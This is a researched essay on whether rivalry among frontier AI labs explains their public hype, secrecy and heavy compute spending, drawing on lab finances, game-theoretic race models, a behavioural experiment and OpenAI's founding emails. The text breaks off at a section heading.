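# Racing to build AGI first: how competition shapes hype, secrecy and spending on compute at frontier AI labs

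## The contest to build AGI and the three behaviours in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes in a short comparison of definitions that several companies have said they intend to build AGI. These companies are competing to build it first.

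Critics, economists and some of the companies' own leaders argue that this rivalry explains why the companies make large claims in public, publish less of their research than they once did, and bet on ever more computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were both racing towards systems that people may be unable to control. The effect of rivalry is hard to test because every company at the front has rivals, and nobody can observe how the same company would behave without them.

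### Models, compute and weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, a company runs it on huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Training the model and running it for customers both take computing power, or "compute", which people in the field measure in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical power or money.

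A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Scaling means improving models mainly by making them larger and using more data and compute. Labs plan it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

An open-weights model is one whose weights the lab has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The lab may still keep its data and methods secret. A closed model stays on servers that the lab or its partners control, and customers use it over the internet.

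### No agreed finish line

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term for AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's definition is based on paid work rather than mental ability, so a system that outperformed people at most paid work but learned nothing from experience could meet it. That system would do badly on the scheme later proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. The scheme lists ten mental faculties, including learning and memory, and would compare a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Under this scheme, a score below the median on even one faculty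 counts as a significant weakness.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposes a harder test, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another academic proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%.

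The term "AGI" has never had a single meaning. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on international security for systems that could serve in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

By the autumn of 2026 these differences were leading people to opposite conclusions about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A month later Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that opinions do not divide along company lines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models already qualified as AGI, while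 Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

Testing has not settled the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Brockman conceded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had not happened that way.

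For some years money hung on the definition. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording over time:

- In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license "pre-AGI" technologies, and its charter supplied the only public definition.
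- In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given its investors. These put AGI at the point where OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.
- In April 2026 new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

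So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, the word no longer had a contractual effect. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI had become more of a mission-level idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Such a race has no agreed end, and any company can claim to have won by its own definition.

### The developers

| Developer (main models) | Started | Who pays | Best model in late 2026 |
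|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | 2015 | Microsoft, Amazon and other investors; subscribers and business customers | Closed |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | 2010 as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Closed |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2021 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other investors; mainly business customers | Closed |
| Meta (Muse, earlier Llama) | 2013 as a research lab; reorganised in 2025 | Meta's advertising business | Closed, with some smaller models open |
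| xAI (Grok) | 2023 | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed it in 2026 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Chiefly High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Open |
| Other Chinese labs, such as Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) | Z.ai 2019; Moonshot and the Qwen models 2023 | Investors; Alibaba pays for its own | Mostly open |
| Mistral | 2023 | Investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML | Mostly open |
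| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Venture investors | No public release known |

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because the company had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October. On the day of the listing, Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* reported an expected price of $83 a share, which would value the company at more than $1 trillion.

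Customers already cover most of Anthropic's running costs. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of about $16.3 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the same months came largely from an accounting revaluation of convertible bonds. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone.

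Anthropic has signed long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep providing money.

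Some of those investors are also suppliers, and some are competitors. According to trend's *Anthropic-Börsengang*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the chip companies AMD and TSMC agreed to buy a further $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing. Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini, rents it computing power and owns part of it. Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The competitors are therefore not fully separate, and one does not necessarily lose when another gets ahead.

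Companies with a profitable parent are looking for outside money as well. Meta aims to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, or $86.2 billion including additional shares. It has since signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

The American companies in the table keep their best models closed, while Mistral and most of the Chinese labs let people download theirs. Meta became known in the field for its downloadable Llama models but now keeps its strongest model closed.

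### Hype, secrecy and spending on compute

The launch of Astra provides an example of all three behaviours.

Hype means public claims about capability or timing that go beyond the evidence outsiders can check, not publicity in general. After the launch, Brockman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, both declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

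Secrecy here means withholding the kinds of methods and results that labs used to publish. When Stratechery asked for the size and architecture of Astra, Brockman said OpenAI was not talking about such details.

A compute-heavy strategy relies more on scaling than on cheaper ways to improve models. OpenAI trained Astra in its first training run to use more than 100,000 graphics processors, the specialised chips that do most AI computing.

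### The problem of proof

Competition could explain each of these behaviours, but so could other motives. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* that the company is "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because he believes in universal prosperity, which he thinks requires a great deal of cheap AI infrastructure. On secrecy, OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter, more than four years before ChatGPT set off the present contest, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. As for large claims, Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. Restraint is also open to several explanations. When OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in the summer of 2026, Siegler listed as possible reasons fear of losing control, a shortage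 of compute, a wish to cut spending before going public and a wish to shut out competitors.

Public statements cannot settle the matter, because a company that bought chips purely out of fear of its rivals would have good reason to publish the same sentence about prosperity. The charter is also less clear-cut than it looks, since it already expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

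A lab can also have more than one of these motives at once. For example, a lab needs to fear a rival that scales only if scaling works. The claim that rivalry explains a behaviour is therefore best read as saying that the lab would do less of it if its rivals were fewer, weaker or more distant. Nobody can observe what would happen in that case, but three kinds of evidence bear on it.

Emails, memos and investor documents from the time can reveal reasons that a company would not give in public. One example is the gap between OpenAI's charter and the $100 billion figure in its investor papers. In another, Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win the race to AGI (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). But people also have motives for what they say in private.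 A manager who wants longer hours has reason to mention a rival, and many internal emails become public through lawsuits, in which each side picks the ones that help it. A share prospectus falls somewhere between public and private speech, because the company is liable for false statements in it and is also selling something. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.

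The arrival of a new rival can serve as a rough natural experiment on how competition affects a lab's behaviour. Google had developed the technology behind large language models in-house and, in Siegler's account, should have had a lead of several years, yet it was unprepared for the race. If Google published less or spent more soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, rivalry is an obvious possible cause. But ChatGPT also revealed how many people wanted such a product, which would have led even a company with no competitors to spend more. Models were also growing more capable over the same period, which gave labs new safety reasons for secrecy. This kind of evidence is strong only if the change in behaviour closely follows the rival's arrival and other changes in that period are small.

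If rivalry drives secrecy, labs with a lead to protect should be more secretive than labs without one. But the leading labs also have the most dangerous models, so they may keep them closed for safety, to protect their lead, or both. Unusual cases are more informative, such as a strong lab with no product to sell or a company that stops competing for the lead. Microsoft and Amazon come close to the second case, since their chief executives have both said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. However, their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic make this easier to say, and both companies still have teams working on frontier models.

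### Three views

The structural view is that the first-mover advantage is large enough to force every lab to hurry. This advantage is a benefit that the first to arrive gains and later arrivals cannot soon take away. Abraham and colleagues formalise this view, though for two countries rather than for companies. A more accusing view is that lab leaders chose to race and now use the race as an excuse. Defenders of the labs reply that scaling works, some secrecy is prudent and the big claims are sincere, so the labs would behave in much the same way without rivals.

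## The view that the prize for being first forces every lab's hand

On the structural view, a lab can race without wanting to. Its leaders may prefer to take more time for safety work, publish more freely and spend less on chips. But if the first-mover advantage is large enough, a lab that does these things while its rivals don't will fall behind and may lose more than it gains. Every lab can see that the others face the same choice, so none expects the others to hold back.

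Abraham and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they defect than if they cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the comparison for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI. The distinction matters because in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would keep racing even if it knew that its rivals were about to slow down. If the race is some other kind of game, a believable promise from rivals to slow down might be enough to stop it.

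### Trading safety for speed

Economists and philosophers have built several models of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early one that later papers still cite.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

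Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and runs from 0 to 1. At enmity 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. The runner-up can let the leader win. That is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth just under s − Δ. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

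s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without the algebra. The result holds for any number of teams because only the gap between the top two matters.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, because the runner-up gets nothing from a rival's success and would overtake if it could do so with any safety above zero.

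Both teams would gain if the leader could take its time. At enmity 0.5, a completely safe win would be worth 1 to the leader instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to the runner-up instead of 0.2. But the runner-up cannot credibly promise to hold back, because overtaking such a careful leader would be worth almost 0.8 to it. This illustrates the structural view, since disaster is the most likely result even though nobody wants one and the stronger team always wins.

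### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any capability, including its own. They think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The same cut reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en).

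In another version each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the biggest risks. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
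| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, and so, less obviously, does more information about rivals. A leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts its safety almost to zero. A team that cannot see its rivals has to choose one safety level for both close and easy races, and it stays careful because it fears causing a disaster in a race it would have won anyway.

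There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. And when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the danger, because a weak team taking risks is then less likely to win.

In this model, a lab usually makes the race safer by hiding how capable its systems are, while publishing its test scores helps rivals see how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge private when capability or enmity is high, but they caution that secrecy undermines the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

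### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

The teams in that model always have something to gain from building AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when they have nothing to gain. In this paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Firms still race when the market is larger than a critical size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI for a firm turns from positive to negative.

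An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. Building AGI then has an expected value of −6.5. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it faces the same risk with no prize, so its expected value is −15. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda says a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

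This would explain why some lab leaders warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology they warn about. It would also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up. The model shows that such a leader could be sincere, but it gives no way to tell a sincere leader from one who merely finds the argument convenient.

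Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because each firm has enough to spend on both safety and speed, so a lab that buys more chips does not always make the race more dangerous.

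According to UChicago Harris, a firm that could convincingly commit to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too, which could leave all of them better off. This result counts against the view that competition leaves labs no choice, though a lab would have difficulty making such a commitment believable.

### When two firms can slow down together

In both of these models, firms decide only once, but real labs can watch one another and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed).

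Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than racing speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that line, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. "Pacing" here means staying exactly on the safety line.

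The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how risky it is to race from the safety line onwards. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- Below 0.5, the firms race and cannot keep up permanent pacing. They are not trapped, because each earns more when both race than when both pace. If anyone needs protection from the race, it is the public.
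- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing can both last. Both firms prefer pacing, but against a rival that always races the best reply is to race.
- Above 1, pacing can still last but unconditional racing cannot. A firm slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, so slowing down was a mistake.

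The middle range is therefore closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, and this supports the LessWrong essay's objection, at least for this model. The stag hunt structure also weakens the claim that the prize forces every lab to race, because each firm in this range races only if it expects its rival to.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

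Enough secrecy about new models turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Labs use new models internally before the public sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the moment a firm makes progress and the moment its rival finds out. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival is still pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other values as before, their formulas give each firm 0.40 from mutual pacing. A firm that cheats gets about 0.34 if its rival notices at once and up to 0.42 if the rival never notices, so beyond a certain delay a firm does better by cheating. Both firms would still prefer to pace together, but each now has a reason to break the arrangement whatever the other does.

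Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens only at intermediate levels of risk. If racing is safe enough, pacing fails with or without secrecy, and if it is dangerous enough, pacing can survive any delay.

This reverses the 2013 model's lesson about secrecy. In that model, a team that learns it has a close rival can only respond by cutting safety, because it moves once and cannot reward restraint later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use the same information to check that their rival is keeping to the agreed pace. Secrecy about capabilities may therefore reduce the danger among labs that cannot cooperate, but increase it among labs that might.

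### How much of the speed comes from the contest

The models so far show when rivalry can produce a race, but not how much of the labs' speed it accounts for. Gan (2026) tries to estimate that amount in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Three identical labs pass through a "takeoff", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab through the takeoff sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

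Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. Labs race faster than they would under this rule, for two reasons. Each wants to take the prize from the others, which Gan calls the contest. Each also counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. Both reasons require rivals, but only the contest depends on the prize for being first.

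| | Share of compute on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | not given | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Taking away the contest first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate the race from the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

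These figures assume that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a number Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, averaging 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted danger are enough in the model to push the labs' research share past one half without the contest. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although Gan points out that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

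The calibration has a more basic weakness as an explanation of why labs race. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The labs' payoff leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. If real labs spent half their compute on research because it was profitable along the way, or because their leaders thought AI would do great good, the method would still attribute the spending to the contest. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and acknowledges that the contest's share of a lab's incentive follows largely from the assumption about compute. The numbers show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

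In Gan's model, when one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what it would be if every lab made the same cut. By Gan's formulas, the slow lab would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly 1%. If it made a smaller cut, its rivals would barely change their pace. This result is much less hopeful than the finding that a committed firm leads others to slow down. Gan attributes the rivals' response to the size of the prize compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

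In Gan's model, too, each lab races harder when it has more competitors. Two labs would each spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three would spend 50% and four would spend as much as the model allows. This result assumes that the total danger from the industry stays the same however many labs share it. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

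More safety work helps less than one might expect if labs keep racing. When every lab in Gan's model must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. If the labs followed a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that firms calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

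In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

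With a 90% maximum, the game is the kind of trap the structural view describes. Each player earns 59 units if both choose Safe for nine rounds, but can expect about 7 if both choose Unsafe throughout. Yet a player who makes a single Unsafe move against an opponent who always plays Safe can expect about 99.

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with the 10% maximum and about 56% in each of the groups with the 60% and 90% maximums. That difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group only after seeing how people behaved in the other two. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference. They also measured each player's general appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict how the player behaved in the race.

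The opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high in the simplest model that included the opponent's last move, and about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in fuller models. The researchers had not predicted this result. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

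The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Only one of the four main models that include a player's position shows a significant tendency to play Unsafe when behind, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Even in that model, the tendency applies after rounds in which both players chose Safe. In two of the other models, the estimate suggests that players are less likely to play Unsafe when behind.

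The experiment is also a limited test of whether competition causes recklessness. Everyone in it had a rival, so it cannot show how many people playing alone would have chosen Unsafe anyway for the higher pay. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the models concern disasters that hurt everyone. The players were members of the public with a few pounds at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. Their result is better evidence that people take risks in response to a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them reckless.

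### What the models take for granted

The models assume a prize for being first without showing that real labs face one. Determining how large and lasting that prize would be requires evidence about the AI industry. Most of the models also assume a clear finish, which the race to AGI lacks. A lab that can declare itself the winner may not feel the same pressure as a team in these models, which can lose.

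They also treat the competitors as separate, ignoring the stakes that some AI companies hold in their rivals. A company with such a stake gains when the rival succeeds, which lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Halving enmity doubles the safety level that a leader with a small advantage can maintain, so cross-ownership could matter a good deal.

Enmity also depends on what people believe. If a lab's leaders convince themselves that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, they will take more risks to prevent it, and their rivals will have to respond. The level of enmity is an input to the model, so the model cannot show whether the leaders had good grounds for it or talked themselves into it.

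In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing is not in the interest of the major players, above all powerful states. They think advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, labs may be responding sensibly to a mistaken belief about the value of winning.

Finally, in the models, safety slows a lab down. But some safety work may help a lab compete, since business customers have reason to pay more for a system that follows instructions. To that extent, the conflict between safety and speed is smaller than the models imply.

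### From safety to compute, secrecy and hype

The labs in these models don't choose how many chips to buy, how much research to publish or how far to exaggerate. Applying the models to each of those choices requires a further argument.

The same argument applies to compute, except that labs give up money instead of safety. A lab that buys more chips can train a better model sooner. Part of its gain is its rivals' loss, and that part cancels out when the rivals buy more chips too. The labs would then spend more in total than if they could agree on a limit. The models can't be used to estimate how much more, because compute in Gan's model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing directly for development.

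The argument also depends on scaling working, and if it does, a lab with no rivals would have reason to buy a lot of compute too. With rivals, one lab's spending should also rise when another's does, especially if the two are close. It is less clear that a lab far behind should follow the same strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments on tournaments in which people gamble more when they are unlikely to win. A lab that copies the leader's method with less money will probably stay behind, so a race should push it towards a cheaper or more unusual method.

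The case for secrecy follows from one of Gan's results. If every lab published all its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But a lab that publishes alone gives up its head start and gets nothing in return. On Gan's figures, each month of lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, so even a modest discovery is worth keeping secret. A race therefore discourages publishing, which is a form of cooperation, just as it discourages caution.

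This argument applies to methods, but it is less certain that labs benefit from hiding their results. In the 2013 model, the leader benefits if the runner-up overestimates the gap between them. At enmity 0.5, if the runner-up believed the gap was 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader could be more careful and still win, at a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. So a race gives labs a reason to advertise their results while concealing their methods.

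That is also one way rivalry can lead to hype. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams know the true gap between them, so nobody can bluff. A real lab can claim more than outsiders can check, and its rivals may believe it. But if labs respond to one another as the players in the experiment did, the bluff could backfire, because a rival that thinks it is losing may take more risks instead of giving up.

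Competition could also encourage hype in a more ordinary way, through the need for money and staff. None of the models includes investors, customers or recruits, but if bold claims attract them, a lab that speaks modestly will have less to spend than one that boasts. A monopolist raising money would have much the same reason to claim that AGI is near, though, so rivalry explains that claim less well than it explains claims to be ahead of other labs.

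## The view that labs chose to race and use the race as an excuse

The models behind the structural view start with several teams already racing, while critics of the labs ask how the race began. They point to particular people who chose to found a company, aim it at AGI and raise enough money to compete with the largest technology firms. The critics argue that these people then described the race they had joined as beyond their control. Once the founders accepted that someone else would build AGI anyway, they could, in the critics' view, use that belief to defend raising more money, publishing less or moving faster.

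The critics say the labs had a choice about entering the race, and they distrust companies that cite competitive pressure whenever it supports what they already want. They can still accept that the labs now put real pressure on one another.

### Founding a second lab because of Google

OpenAI matters most to this argument because much of its founders' private correspondence is public. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, and both sides released messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order.

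In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he described the project's mission as creating the first general AI. Google had bought DeepMind, the best-known lab with that aim, in 2014.

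In only four sentences, Altman moved from the belief that nobody could stop AI to a plan for building it. He did not discuss whether a second lab would make Google hurry. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety, so founding a second lab starts the race.

The founders thought an AGI controlled by Google would be worse. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because he believed it wanted a single mind to rule the world. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later told him they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The published emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted one. In the model's terms, OpenAI's founders felt very high enmity almost from the start.

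Rivalry also shaped one of OpenAI's first public claims. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce funding of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024).

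OpenAI's founders discussed secrecy within weeks of the launch. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied that he agreed.

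So openness was partly a recruiting tactic. But the exchange doesn't fit the idea that competition later forced OpenAI to close, because the argument for publishing less was about safety, and competition for researchers was the reason to publish more. OpenAI did not entirely hide the plan. Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker that said OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology, though it left out recruitment.

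### One rival, many plans

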